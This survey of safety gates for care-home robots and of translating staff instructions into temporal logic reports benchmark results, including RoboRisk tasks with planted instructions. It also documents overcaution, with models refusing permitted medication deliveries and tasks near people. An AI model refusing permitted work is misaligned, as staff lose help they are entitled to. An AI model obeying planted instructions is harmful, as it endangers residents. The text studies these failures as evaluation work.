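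From here on, an ordinary program decides by going through fixed rules in order and applying the first one whose condition is true. "Severe" means a severity of high or critical, unless the operator changes this threshold.

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A matched hazard is severe and nothing can prevent it | Reject |
| R1b | A matched hazard is severe and the model does not know whether anything can prevent it | Defer and ask the user |
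| R2 | A hazard has no template | Defer until somebody writes one |
| R3 | Critical information is missing | Defer and ask the user |
| R3b | A matched hazard is critical, but the model is unsure that it exists | Defer and ask the user |
| R4 | None of the above | Authorize |

Now the nurse asks for the soup, and the profile has no information about the person in room 4. Suppose the model lists the burn, collision and choking hazards from the table. The first two have templates and are preventable, so neither triggers a rule that stops the robot. Choking is severe, because some frail people cannot safely swallow thin liquids, and the model cannot determine whether the robot could prevent it.

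If the library contains a template for choking, R1b applies and SafeGate asks the nurse whether the resident can swallow ordinary soup. If she says yes, SafeGate reruns the analysis with the new profile, the choking hazard disappears, and R4 authorizes the delivery. If she says no, the model should then report a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent, and R1 rejects the command.

If the library has no template for choking, R1b cannot apply, because it covers only matched hazards. R2 applies instead, and the nurse's answer is not enough to release the soup until somebody writes a template.

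The model might also list the resident's condition only as missing information, without reporting choking as a hazard. If the model marks that item as critical, it triggers R3 and a question; otherwise it triggers no rule and the robot sets off. The nurse's words and the six rules are the same in all these cases, so the outcome depends on how the language model labelled one item.

This limits what anyone can prove about the gate. An engineer can establish from the rules that SafeGate never authorizes a command whose report contains a matched, severe and unpreventable hazard. To conclude that it never authorizes a dangerous command, the engineer must also assume that the report lists every hazard and labels each one correctly. This assumption serves the same purpose as the assumption that the detector reports everyone in the corridor, but it is harder to test because nobody has a complete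 list of hazards to compare the report with.

### The 230-command benchmark

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 invented commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation. They compared it with two language models that made the same three-way choice from a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, which check plans against constraints in temporal logic.

| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
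|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate (using GPT-4o) | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

The most striking comparison, with SELP and RoboGuard, is unfair. SELP assumes that the instruction is safe and focuses on the plan, and neither system can ask a question. Their results mainly confirm that a plan checker does not also screen instructions.

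GPT-4o with a single prompt is a better comparison, since SafeGate uses the same model. It also accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, though its true rate could still be up to about 3%. SafeGate's own zero is therefore no evidence that its templates and rules help to block unsafe commands. They do help with safe commands, since SafeGate accepted 77 out of 83 and the single prompt only 43. At these rates, if a care home gave its robot forty safe commands a day, SafeGate would interrupt about three of them and the single prompt about nineteen.

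SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. The reported percentages imply that there were 46 such commands, and that SafeGate deferred on 13 of them and the single prompt on 42. SafeGate's structure seems to have prevented many necessary questions along with the unnecessary ones. Obi and colleagues do not report how many of the other 33 commands SafeGate authorized or rejected, only that it authorizes those it can resolve "through structured reasoning". If the commands were correctly labeled ambiguous, SafeGate had to guess a missing fact each time it authorized one.

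Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark and the first set of templates, so the two probably cover similar hazards. In a real care home, more hazards would lack a template, and R2 would stop more deliveries. A current model would presumably write better hazard reports than GPT-4o, but it would also do better with a single prompt, so the advantage of the rules could shrink.

A further test used 30 simulated scenes, ten for each of the dangers described at the start of this section. SafeGate blocked all 30 commands, while RoboGuard authorized 28. SELP blocked most of the commands that would have left a hazard, but it authorized all ten with missing information because it derives its constraints from the words of the command. But every scene was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

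### Gates that are learned models

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the decision to a learned model. Its first gate sends the instruction, the current camera images and a short history to Jev, a fast model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The instruction passes if the score is above 0.5. Later gates score each action, and each release or pour, in the same way. Every gate receives the same 13 safety rules in plain English, as does the planner, the language model that chooses the robot's actions.

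To test this, Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Some tasks have inherently harmful goals, while others need a safer route, change halfway through, contain planted instructions or depend on a fact from an earlier request. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand, also count as harmful.

In simulation, LEASH reduced the share of harmful runs from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra, from 18.5% to 1.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 9.1% to 5.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. For GPT-6 Luna, a weaker planner, the share fell from 61.2% to 12.7%. On the physical robot, Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of 13 runs with LEASH, compared with 10 without it. Planted instructions succeeded only once against the stronger planners, in a run without LEASH.

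Screening instructions contributed less to these results than one might expect. Jev blocked only about 52% of the unsafe goals. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves, with the safety rules in their prompts. GPT-6 Luna often failed to refuse them and caused harm in 21% of the runs with harmful goals, despite the gate. A gate like this therefore gives the least protection when the planner is weak, even though a weak planner makes it more necessary. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the 13 rules, because the planners without LEASH received no rules. Adding the rules to the prompt, without the gates, might have achieved much of the improvement.

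Jev takes 1.5 to 2 seconds per decision. In the same role, GPT-6 Luna judged instructions more accurately (86% against 81%) but took about 12 seconds. Twelve seconds is too long to wait before every movement of an arm, though a nurse could reasonably wait that long once per delivery.

### Refusing, asking and proceeding

With fixed rules, the same hazard report always leads to the same decision, and the log shows which rule applied. If SafeGate rejects the soup instruction, the nurse can find out why, whereas Jev returns only a score without a reason. The home can also change a template or a threshold in SafeGate and know what effect that will have.

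Learned judgment can cover hazards that nobody wrote down, and it can use the scene itself. For example, a camera image may show a power strip under the bowl that no description mentions. SafeGate relies on learned judgment for the same purpose when its model fills the twelve cells. A sensible design uses a model to search for hazards as widely as possible, then applies fixed rules to determine what to do about those it finds. The standing requirements should apply regardless of the outcome of either step.

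Refusing too much leaves permitted tasks undone, which harm rates don't measure. In RoboRisk's medication tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused to deliver even the first, permitted dose in all 15 runs, with or without LEASH. Across all the tasks that depend on memory, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, and adding LEASH cut the share of safely completed runs from 67% to 49%.

The effect was stronger around people. GPT-6 Astra safely completed 30 of 36 simulated runs that involved moving a hazardous object, such as a knife or a dumbbell, around a person's arm or handing over a sharp tool. On the physical robot, neither it nor three other leading models completed either of the two corresponding tasks. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the dummy's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started work at once. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models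 overcautious near people. If a care-home robot, which works near people all day, refuses half of what staff ask, they will do the work themselves or look for wordings that get past the gate.

A robot that refuses an instruction can also propose an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. If the resident in room 4 cannot swallow thin soup, the robot could offer to take the bowl back to the kitchen to have the soup thickened.

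Asking helps only if the answer supplies the missing fact. In the LEASH experiments, every question from a planner received the same reply, which gave permission to proceed but no new information. A busy nurse may well do the same, answering "Yes, go ahead" without saying whether the resident can swallow, so the gate should accept only a reply that answers the question. It then has to treat that answer as true because it cannot check it.

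## Translating an instruction into temporal logic

The care home can pay an engineer to write its standing requirements in logic once, but the nurse gives instructions all day and has no time to write formulas. For a checker to compare the robot's plan with her request, a program has to translate each instruction into a formula as she gives it.

A formula is syntactically correct if a checker can parse it, and semantically correct if it also expresses what the speaker meant. G(p → X c) is syntactically correct, but it requires the robot to enter the corridor whenever somebody is there.

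A translation can be well formed but have the wrong meaning. Planetarium, a benchmark published by Max Zuo and colleagues in 2024, tests how well models translate descriptions into PDDL, an older formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o's output was well formed 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. Recent models do much better with temporal logic, but most of their remaining errors are still errors of meaning, not syntax.

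### From the nurse's sentence to a formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work into lifting, grounding and translation. Lifting finds the phrases that describe the world and replaces each with a placeholder. The nurse's sentence becomes:

prop1, and never prop2 while prop3.

Grounding ties each placeholder to something the robot can sense or control.

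| Placeholder | Phrase | Grounded meaning |
|---|---|---|
| prop1 | bring the soup from the kitchen to room 4 | r ∧ h |
| prop2 | enter the corridor | ¬c ∧ X c |
| prop3 | someone is in it | p |

The last step builds a formula from the words that remain, "and never … while":

F prop1 ∧ G(prop3 → ¬prop2)

Putting the grounded meanings back gives

F(r ∧ h) ∧ G(p → ¬(¬c ∧ X c))

Under the second half, when a person is reported, the robot must not go from outside to inside at the next step. If it is outside now, it must therefore stay outside next, which is the familiar clause G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c).

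The difficult entry in the table is "enter the corridor". Entering is a change of state, but the robot's list of propositions contains only c, for being in the corridor. A translator that picks the nearest item on the list produces G(p → ¬c), which forbids the robot from being in the corridor whenever a person is there. A resident can cause a violation by walking in while the robot is halfway across. If the environment model allows this, a checker will reject every plan that uses the corridor, and the robot will not deliver the soup to room 4.

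Lifting has its own difficulties. The lifting program has to connect "it" in "someone is in it" to the corridor. A language model may also alter the sentence while copying it with placeholders. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the copy lost the word "eventually", which the formula needed. The paper's own system, GraFT, uses a small network that assigns a number to each word of the original sentence, so it cannot drop a word. Words that refer to the same thing get the same number.

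### Asking a model directly

The simplest method is to give a general-purpose model the sentence and ask for the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested this with six models and 15 requirements from seven industrial and university software documents. Each prompt contained two worked examples. The models had to choose their own propositions and explain how the formula matched the text. Every model translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand.

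They report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of five attempts were correct, the estimate is

1 − C(5 − *c*, *k*) / C(5, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two correct attempts out of five, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, and a group of three contains a correct formula with probability 0.9.

| Model | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
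|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The first column matters most for a care home. The other two assume that someone can pick the correct formula from several candidates, and a person who can do that could probably have written the formula themselves.

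Newcomb and Ochoa counted only two syntax errors, compared with 32 cases where the formula left out part of the requirement, 29 badly formulated propositions and 23 formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Some formulas had more than one fault. The badly formulated propositions often described a change, such as "the system state changes to …", without making clear whether this was a state or an event. An instruction such as "enter the corridor" could easily lead to the same mistake.

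Long requirements were not necessarily hard to translate. One the researchers had rated hard described a failed connection, followed by repeated attempts until one of several things happened. All 30 translations of it were correct, probably because its wording follows the order of an implication and an "until". Under a much shorter requirement, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Only about 8 of its 30 translations were correct, because the models tended to formalise either the speaker's half or the listeners' half and omit the other.

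### An implication that points the wrong way

The worst results came from a requirement that allowed manual override of a system except under two conditions. About 5 of the 30 translations were correct, and only two of the six models produced a correct one. A typical answer from GPT 5-mini meant "if neither condition holds, override is permitted".

This sounds like the requirement, and the fault is easier to see in the corridor. Suppose that the nurse says, "The robot may enter the corridor except while someone is in it," and let m mean that the software permits the robot to enter. The corresponding wrong answer is

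G(¬p → m)

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. When the detector reports a person, ¬p is false, so the implication is true whatever m is. Software that permits entry at all times satisfies this formula on every trace, including those in which the robot runs into somebody. The prohibition needs the arrow to point the other way:

G(m → ¬p)

If entry is permitted, then nobody is reported. The wrong formula includes the nurse's statement that the robot may go in when the corridor is clear, but it omits the half of the sentence that protects residents. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that a person check any complicated formula containing an implication. The home could also ask staff to phrase safety conditions as prohibitions ("never enter while …"), which state that protection explicitly.

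### Ten requirements at once

A robot usually has to satisfy several requirements at once, and one wrong formula can be enough to cause harm. If GPT 5.2 has a 0.83 chance of translating each requirement correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it translates ten requirements without error is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%.

That figure assumes that all requirements are equally hard, but the success rate for a single requirement, averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.17 to 1.00. Ten requirements with a success rate of 0.97, typical of the easy ones, would all be translated correctly about 74% of the time. If the override requirement replaced one of them, the chance would drop to about 13%. An engineer therefore learns more by checking the text for exceptions and contrasting roles than by looking at a model's average score.

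It is also doubtful that the errors are independent, because they share causes. A model that misreads "except" in one requirement will probably misread it in the next, and a badly defined proposition makes every formula that uses it wrong. Because such errors cluster, more sets would be entirely correct than the multiplication predicts, and the faulty sets would contain more errors each.

Repeated attempts at the same requirement are not independent either. If every attempt at the override requirement had the same independent 0.17 chance of success, about 61% of the models would have produced at least one correct formula in five tries, but only a third did. Six models are a small sample, but the result suggests that asking again or taking a vote helps least with the requirements that a model misunderstands.

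### Restricting the output with a grammar

A language model writes a formula one token (a word or symbol) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A grammar can rule out most tokens. After "G(", for example, the next token may be a proposition, a negation, another temporal operator or an opening bracket, but it cannot be "∧" or a closing bracket.

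If V is the set of tokens the grammar allows at this point and z(v) is the score of token v, the restricted probability is

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all u in V

Every token outside V gets probability zero. In GraFT, this leaves 1 to 20 candidates from a vocabulary of about 32,000. English and colleagues also apply the restriction during training, so the network doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that the grammar already excludes. With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of the sentences correctly on three benchmarks. Its accuracy fell to between 21.2% and 63.2% when the researchers trained it on two of the benchmarks and tested it on the third, where the LTL grammar was the same but the phrasing of the instructions differed.

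*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tests small models that can run on local computers on 70 requirements, and measures separately whether their formulas are well-formed and whether they are correct. When the prompt only described the grammar, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo produced well-formed formulas 17.1% of the time and correct ones 5.7% of the time. Enforcing the grammar raised these figures to 85.7% and 27.1%. When the program also added similar sentences and their formulas to each prompt, correctness rose to 67.1%, while well-formedness rose only to 92.8%.

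The added examples help partly because some of them nearly contain the answer. On a harder benchmark of 36 sentences, the best version of LTLGUARD scored 75.0%, but only 50.0% after Andresel and colleagues removed stored examples with the same structure as a test sentence. This matters less in a care home, where staff will give similar instructions every day and an engineer can store approved translations of them. The stored formulas also set the home's conventions. When the researchers changed the formula attached to an example, the model's translation of a similar sentence changed in the same way.

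Enforcing a grammar is worthwhile when the model is small, for instance because it must run on site to keep residents' data in the building. Large models gain little from it because they seldom make syntax errors.

### Building the formula in stages

Another approach gives the language model only the part of the task it does well. GPT-4o found nearly all the atomic propositions in the aerospace requirements described earlier but combined them wrongly more often than not. Ma and colleagues built Req2LTL to divide the work accordingly. The language model first finds the scope of the requirement, such as "always" or a particular operating mode. It then splits the rest into smaller and smaller clauses until only atomic propositions remain. The result is a tree, which for the corridor clause might look like this:

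```
Globally
  If
    And
      Not: the robot is in the corridor
      A person is reported in the corridor
    Then Next
      Not: the robot is in the corridor
```

An ordinary program checks that each operator has the right number of branches, then converts the tree to LTL from the leaves upward using fixed rules, so the same tree always gives the same formula.

With Req2LTL, GPT-4o translated 88.4% of the 112 aerospace requirements correctly, compared with 43.8% when asked directly. Working in stages seems to be essential to this improvement. When the model had to produce the whole tree in response to a single prompt, accuracy fell to 58.9%, lower than the 65.2% it reached without any tree.

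The remaining errors came from vague wording. Under one requirement, a control system had to start a manoeuvre "as soon as possible", and the model wrote F, for "eventually", where the engineers meant X, for the next step. Changing the intermediate structure would not fix this error, because the text does not state the deadline. Req2LTL suits long requirements with nested conditions, such as those in a technical standard. For a short instruction such as "bring the soup to room 4", its extra stages would mostly add delay.

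A model can also write a program that assembles the formula. Behrad Rabiei and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 with LTLCodeGen, which takes advantage of how well language models write Python. For the corridor clause, a model might write:

```
outside = Not("c")
clause = Always(Implies(And(outside, "p"), Next(outside)))
```

Each function returns a well-formed piece of LTL, so a program that runs to the end returns a well-formed formula. Code is particularly convenient for repetitive instructions. If the nurse wants soup taken to all twelve rooms on a floor, the model can write a loop over a list of rooms instead of a formula with twelve nearly identical parts. But the functions don't prevent errors of meaning. For example, `Always(Implies(Not("p"), "m"))` runs without an error but returns a formula with the implication reversed.

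### Answering fixed questions

A robot with a limited job needs only a limited range of formulas, so it may not need a model that generates text. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace the generator with a classifier, a network that chooses among given answers. An engineer writes a catalogue of questions and a formula template for each type of request. For the soup robot, the questions and answers might be:

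- Must the robot deliver something? Yes.
- What? The soup.
- Where to? Room 4.
- Must it stay out of a place while a person is there? Yes.
- Which place? The corridor.

The classifier answers all the questions in a single pass through the network. A fixed program then puts the answers into the templates and joins the results with "and". The classifier cannot reverse the implication, because an engineer wrote it into the template and had time to check it. The classifier can still choose the wrong place or miss the restriction.

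A catalogue covers only the formulas that its designer anticipated. Schön and colleagues therefore express a translator's accuracy as a product:

accuracy = P(the catalogue can express the intended formula) × P(the answers are right, given that it can)

The catalogue could express 99.4% of the intended formulas on a benchmark of 678 instructions to a mobile robot, but overall accuracy was 80.0%. Nearly all the errors therefore came from wrong answers, so more questions would hardly have helped.

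For nested formulas that no catalogue anticipates, a second version of the system builds the formula from the top down, asking which symbol belongs in each empty position. The corridor clause would take five passes:

1. G
2. →
3. ∧ on the left, X on the right
4. ¬ and p under the ∧, ¬ under the X
5. c in both remaining positions

An error in an early pass affects everything below it.

Schön and colleagues compared the classifiers with language models on three benchmarks and used a program to test whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference. The figures are percentages of correct translations.

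| Translator | Mobile robot | Unfamiliar nested formulas | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best small language model, trained for the task | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best small language model, untrained | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |

The last two rows show newer models' results with direct prompting. These models received a list of propositions to choose from, along with rules and examples, so their scores are not comparable with Newcomb and Ochoa's. Even with this help, both models got about a quarter of the nested formulas wrong. Each ran only once, and GPT-6 Astra used a low reasoning setting, so it might do better with more time. At Claude Opus 5.5's best rate, a care home that gives its robot forty instructions a day would still get about one wrong formula daily.

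The classifier runs on the robot. For catalogue questions, it took about 0.06 seconds on a laptop and about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. Building nested formulas took 7.5 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. This makes the classifier the better choice for a robot with a fixed list of jobs and an unreliable network connection. A large model is better for instructions nobody anticipated, if somebody checks the result.

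If the classifier finds none of its patterns in an instruction, it returns the formula "true" so that the output is always well formed. Every plan satisfies that formula, including a dangerous one. This would need changing in a care home, where a safer program would report that it could not translate the instruction.

### The loss in grounding

Many published accuracy figures leave out grounding, the step that connects phrases in an instruction to things in the robot's world. In 2023, two systems established the approach of lifting an instruction, which means replacing phrases with placeholders, before translating it. NL2TL used a GPT model for lifting and a smaller trained network to write the formula, but it did not ground the placeholders. Lang2LTL grounded each phrase by comparing it numerically with the entries in a map of known places and choosing the closest.

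English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench to measure the steps separately. It contains thousands of sentences about a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights, all generated from 43 sentence structures. When NL2TL received sentences whose propositions had already been replaced by correct placeholders, it translated 100% of them correctly in all three worlds. With lifting and grounding included, its score fell to between 46.2% and 60.1%.

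The warehouse was the hardest because its sentences seldom use the system's own names. A "long chair" has to become the object `bench`, and a "glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become `wine_glass`. No prompted model grounded every proposition correctly in more than 13% of the warehouse sentences. These models were older, the best being GPT-4.1-mini, so current ones would probably do better.

The end-to-end scores may be too high. They almost exactly match the results of a test that accepts a formula if it is true of one sample trace and false of another. A formula with the wrong object can pass such a test by chance, which would explain how NL2TL scored 46.2% in the warehouse when so few sentences were fully grounded.

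*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recovers most of the loss by turning grounding into two multiple-choice questions. The system reads a list of everything the robot's formulas can mention, sorted by type. The soup robot's list might contain the predicates `at(place)`, `person_in(place)` and `holding(item)`, with four places and one item. For the phrase "in room 4", the network first chooses the predicate `at`. Since `at` takes a place, the program removes the soup from the options, and the network chooses among the dock, the kitchen, the corridor and room 4. In the three test worlds, the network had only four to seven predicates to choose from, and it always chose the right one.

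| Correct formulas, with grounding (%) | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL with prompted grounding | 60.1 | 54.4 | 46.2 |
| Lang2LTL | 73.6 | 59.0 | 38.8 |
| GinSign | 98.3 | 93.4 | 95.0 |

GinSign had been trained on sentences from the same three worlds. When English and colleagues left one world out of training, its F1 score for choosing objects and places in that world, which reflects both wrong and missed choices, fell to between 61% and 73%. A care home should therefore expect to train the system on its own vocabulary, or at least to write a glossary that connects "Mrs Bakker's room" and "the end room" with room 4. Newcomb and Ochoa similarly suggest defining the propositions before the model starts translating.

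Even perfect grounding in this sense only connects "someone is in it" with p. It does not make the person detector any more reliable.

### Instructions about seconds and metres

LTL counts steps and has no numbers of its own, but an engineer can put a number inside a proposition, as with the speed limit v ≤ 0.5. The engineer can do the same with deadlines known in advance. Schön and colleagues' mine rover has propositions that become true after 30, 60 or 120 seconds, and its blasting rule requires the rover to leave the blast zone before the chosen proposition becomes true. If w becomes true ten minutes after the nurse speaks, then "bring the soup within ten minutes" is ¬w U (r ∧ h).

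Signal temporal logic, or STL, is needed when people can name any time or distance they like. Its operators carry a time interval, and its basic statements compare measured quantities with numbers. With time in seconds, the nurse's deadline becomes

F[0, 600] (r ∧ h)

If d is the distance in metres to the nearest resident, then "stay at least a metre away from people" is G(d ≥ 1).

STL also measures by how much a run satisfies a formula. For G(d ≥ 1), this margin is the smallest value of d − 1 during the run. A path that passes a resident at 1.05 metres has a margin of 0.05, and one that passes at 1.6 metres has a margin of 0.6. LTL does not distinguish between these paths, but a planner that uses STL can choose the one with the larger margin. VernaCopter, which Teun van de Laar and colleagues presented in 2024, uses STL to fly a small drone. A language model translates the user's request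 into an STL formula, and an optimisation program computes a flight path that satisfies it.

The accuracy figures for LTL do not apply to STL. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with explicit times from their benchmark because LTL could not express them, and Schön and colleagues leave STL to future work. STL formulas also contain numbers, which a translator can get wrong. In F[0, 600] (r ∧ h), the ten minutes start when the nurse speaks. If she is worried about the soup getting cold, they should start when the robot picks up the bowl, and the formula is G(h → F[0, 600] r). The words "within ten minutes" fit both formulas, but a robot that waits twenty minutes in the kitchen before picking up the soup can satisfy only the second.

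## Checking that the formula says what was meant

"Never enter the corridor while someone is in it" has two plausible readings. The formula used so far, which can be called the entry clause, forbids the robot from going in when the detector reports a person:

G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c)

The sharing clause forbids the robot from being in the corridor together with a reported person:

G ¬(c ∧ p)

This is the formula G(p → ¬c) from the previous section, written differently. It looks stricter than the entry clause, but neither implies the other. Suppose the robot enters an empty corridor and somebody walks in after it:

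{k, h}, {c, h}, {c, h, p}, {r, h}

This trace satisfies the entry clause, because the robot was already inside when the person appeared, but it violates the sharing clause in the third state. Now suppose the robot sets off while somebody is in the corridor, and the person leaves just as it arrives:

{k, h, p}, {c, h}, {r, h}

This trace violates the entry clause and satisfies the sharing clause, since c and p are never true in the same state.

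Many ordinary sentences are ambiguous in this way. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" can mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. A translator has to pick one reading and may also make plain mistakes, so the care home needs ways to check the formula. The table gives five faulty versions of the nurse's clause, each with the first automatic check that would find the fault.

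| Faulty formula | What is wrong | First check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c | A bracket is missing | Parsing |
| G ¬c | "While someone is in it" is missing | Consistency |
| G ¬(c ∧ p) | It forbids sharing the corridor, if the nurse meant only entering | Realizability |
| G((k ∧ c ∧ p) → X ¬c) | The robot can never be in the kitchen and the corridor at once | Vacuity |
| (¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c | Without G, it applies only to the first state | Example traces |

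### Parsing, consistency and realizability

A parser finds missing brackets and misplaced operators, and can reject names that the robot has no proposition for. It accepts every other formula in the table.

A consistency check looks for at least one trace that satisfies all the formulas together. G ¬c passes on its own, since a robot can stay out of the corridor forever. The check fails once the engineer adds the delivery, F(r ∧ h), and formulas for the map, because the only way to room 4 is through the corridor. In the system built by Andresel and colleagues, a solver returns an example trace if the formulas are consistent. If they are not, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that contradict one another. The system shows the conflict to the engineer and sends it back to the language model for repair. An engineer should review such repairs, because the model can remove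 a conflict by weakening the clause that protects residents. For STL, the tools are less mature. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking for a set of requirements as an important open problem.

The engineer can also compare an instruction with the home's standing requirements. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which tests whether every trace that satisfies the new formula also satisfies a list of safety rules. If not, a language model revises the formula using a counterexample. None of the final formulas violated the rules. But joining the rules to any formula with "and" would achieve the same result, and the method assumes the rules are right. One of the paper's example rules, for a car, can require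 the car to have reached its destination in every state, including the first.

A specification is consistent if at least one trace satisfies it, even if that trace depends on people staying out of the way. Realizability is a stricter requirement that treats the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings determine whether p is true, and the robot chooses its next place based on what it has seen so far. The specification is realizable if the robot has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the surroundings do.

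The sharing clause is consistent with the delivery, because the robot can deliver the soup and obey the clause on a day when nobody uses the corridor. But the two are not realizable together, because the robot has to pass through the corridor and somebody can step in just as it arrives. Assuming that the corridor is clear again and again (GF ¬p) does not help, since people can still walk in at that moment. A realizability checker can return this behaviour as a counterstrategy, a way for the surroundings to make every possible robot fail the requirements.

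The entry clause and the delivery, by contrast, are realizable together once the engineer assumes GF ¬p. The robot waits in the kitchen with the soup until p is false and then goes, and the clause still holds if somebody follows it in. The engineer should attach the assumption to the delivery alone:

G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c) ∧ (GF ¬p → F(r ∧ h))

If the assumption covered both halves, the formula would be true of a trace in which somebody stays in the corridor forever and the robot drives into them, because the left side of the implication would be false.

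A realizability check finds formulas that require too much of a robot, but it misses those that require too little, because they are easier for the robot to satisfy.

### Vacuity

Some formulas are true only because their trigger, the part before the arrow, never occurs. The fourth formula in the table applies when the robot is in the kitchen and the corridor at once. The map rules this out, so every plan satisfies the formula, including one in which the robot drives into a resident. To detect this, a checker searches the environment model for a trace on which the trigger becomes true. If there is none, the formula is vacuous. A correct formula can also be vacuous, for instance because the engineer left people out of the environment model and p never changes.

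Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a language model that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never hold and the false claim became provable.

The check does not detect a trigger that occurs too rarely. The last formula in the table lacks the G operator, so it protects residents only in the first state. It still passes because somebody may well be in the corridor then, which means the trigger can occur.

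### Traces that separate two formulas

An engineer can find the missing G by testing the formula on two runs from the first section. The correct formula must accept the uneventful delivery and reject the impatient one. Without the G, the clause is checked only in the first state, when nobody is in the corridor, so it accepts the impatient run.

The entry clause and the sharing clause both accept the uneventful run and reject the impatient one, so these traces cannot be used to tell the two readings apart. The pairs of sample traces in the benchmark by English and colleagues have the same weakness.

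Software can find more useful traces. Given two formulas φ and ψ, a solver searches for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, and then for one that satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a trace on which they disagree, such as the two at the start of this section. Once somebody has described that trace in words, a nurse can accept or reject it without reading any logic.

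Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a complete method on this idea. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the traces a user has labelled so far, and there can be millions. It picks two of these formulas, shows the user a trace that only one of them allows, and discards every formula that the user's answer rules out. In one example, the user of a service robot wants each pickup followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The program's current guess allows a second pickup before the delivery, so the program shows the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, and the user rejects it. The program found the right formula after 16 labelled traces when the user also gave a hint in words, and after 20 without the hint.

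Across 36 target formulas, the program started from ten labelled traces and needed 6.2 more on average, or 2.5 more when it used traces that could occur in a given environment. It identified every target when it compared all the candidates, but a program that never made mistakes stood in for the user. If a nurse mislabelled one trace, the method would permanently discard the right formula. Labelling about sixteen traces is also too much work for a single request, such as bringing a bowl of soup, though it is reasonable for an engineer to do it once for a standing requirement. If only two readings remain, one question is enough to choose between them.

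### What agreement between translations is worth

Instead of asking a person, the home could have two models translate the instruction independently and use a solver to test whether the formulas are equivalent. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two models each mistranslate 20% of instructions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. Even if their wrong answers always match, only about 6% of the formulas they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from instructions that mislead both models in the same way. These make up 10% of all instructions, and on the rest each model errs independently one time in nine. The models then agree on about 82% of instructions, and 13.5% of the agreed formulas are wrong. Adding more models of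 the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because they would mistranslate the misleading instructions in the same way.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured something similar with a single model, having GPT-5.2 translate each instruction into STL five times. When the translations were inconsistent, 77.8% were wrong, compared with 37.5% when they were consistent. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning, but getting the same translation repeatedly is weak evidence that it is correct.

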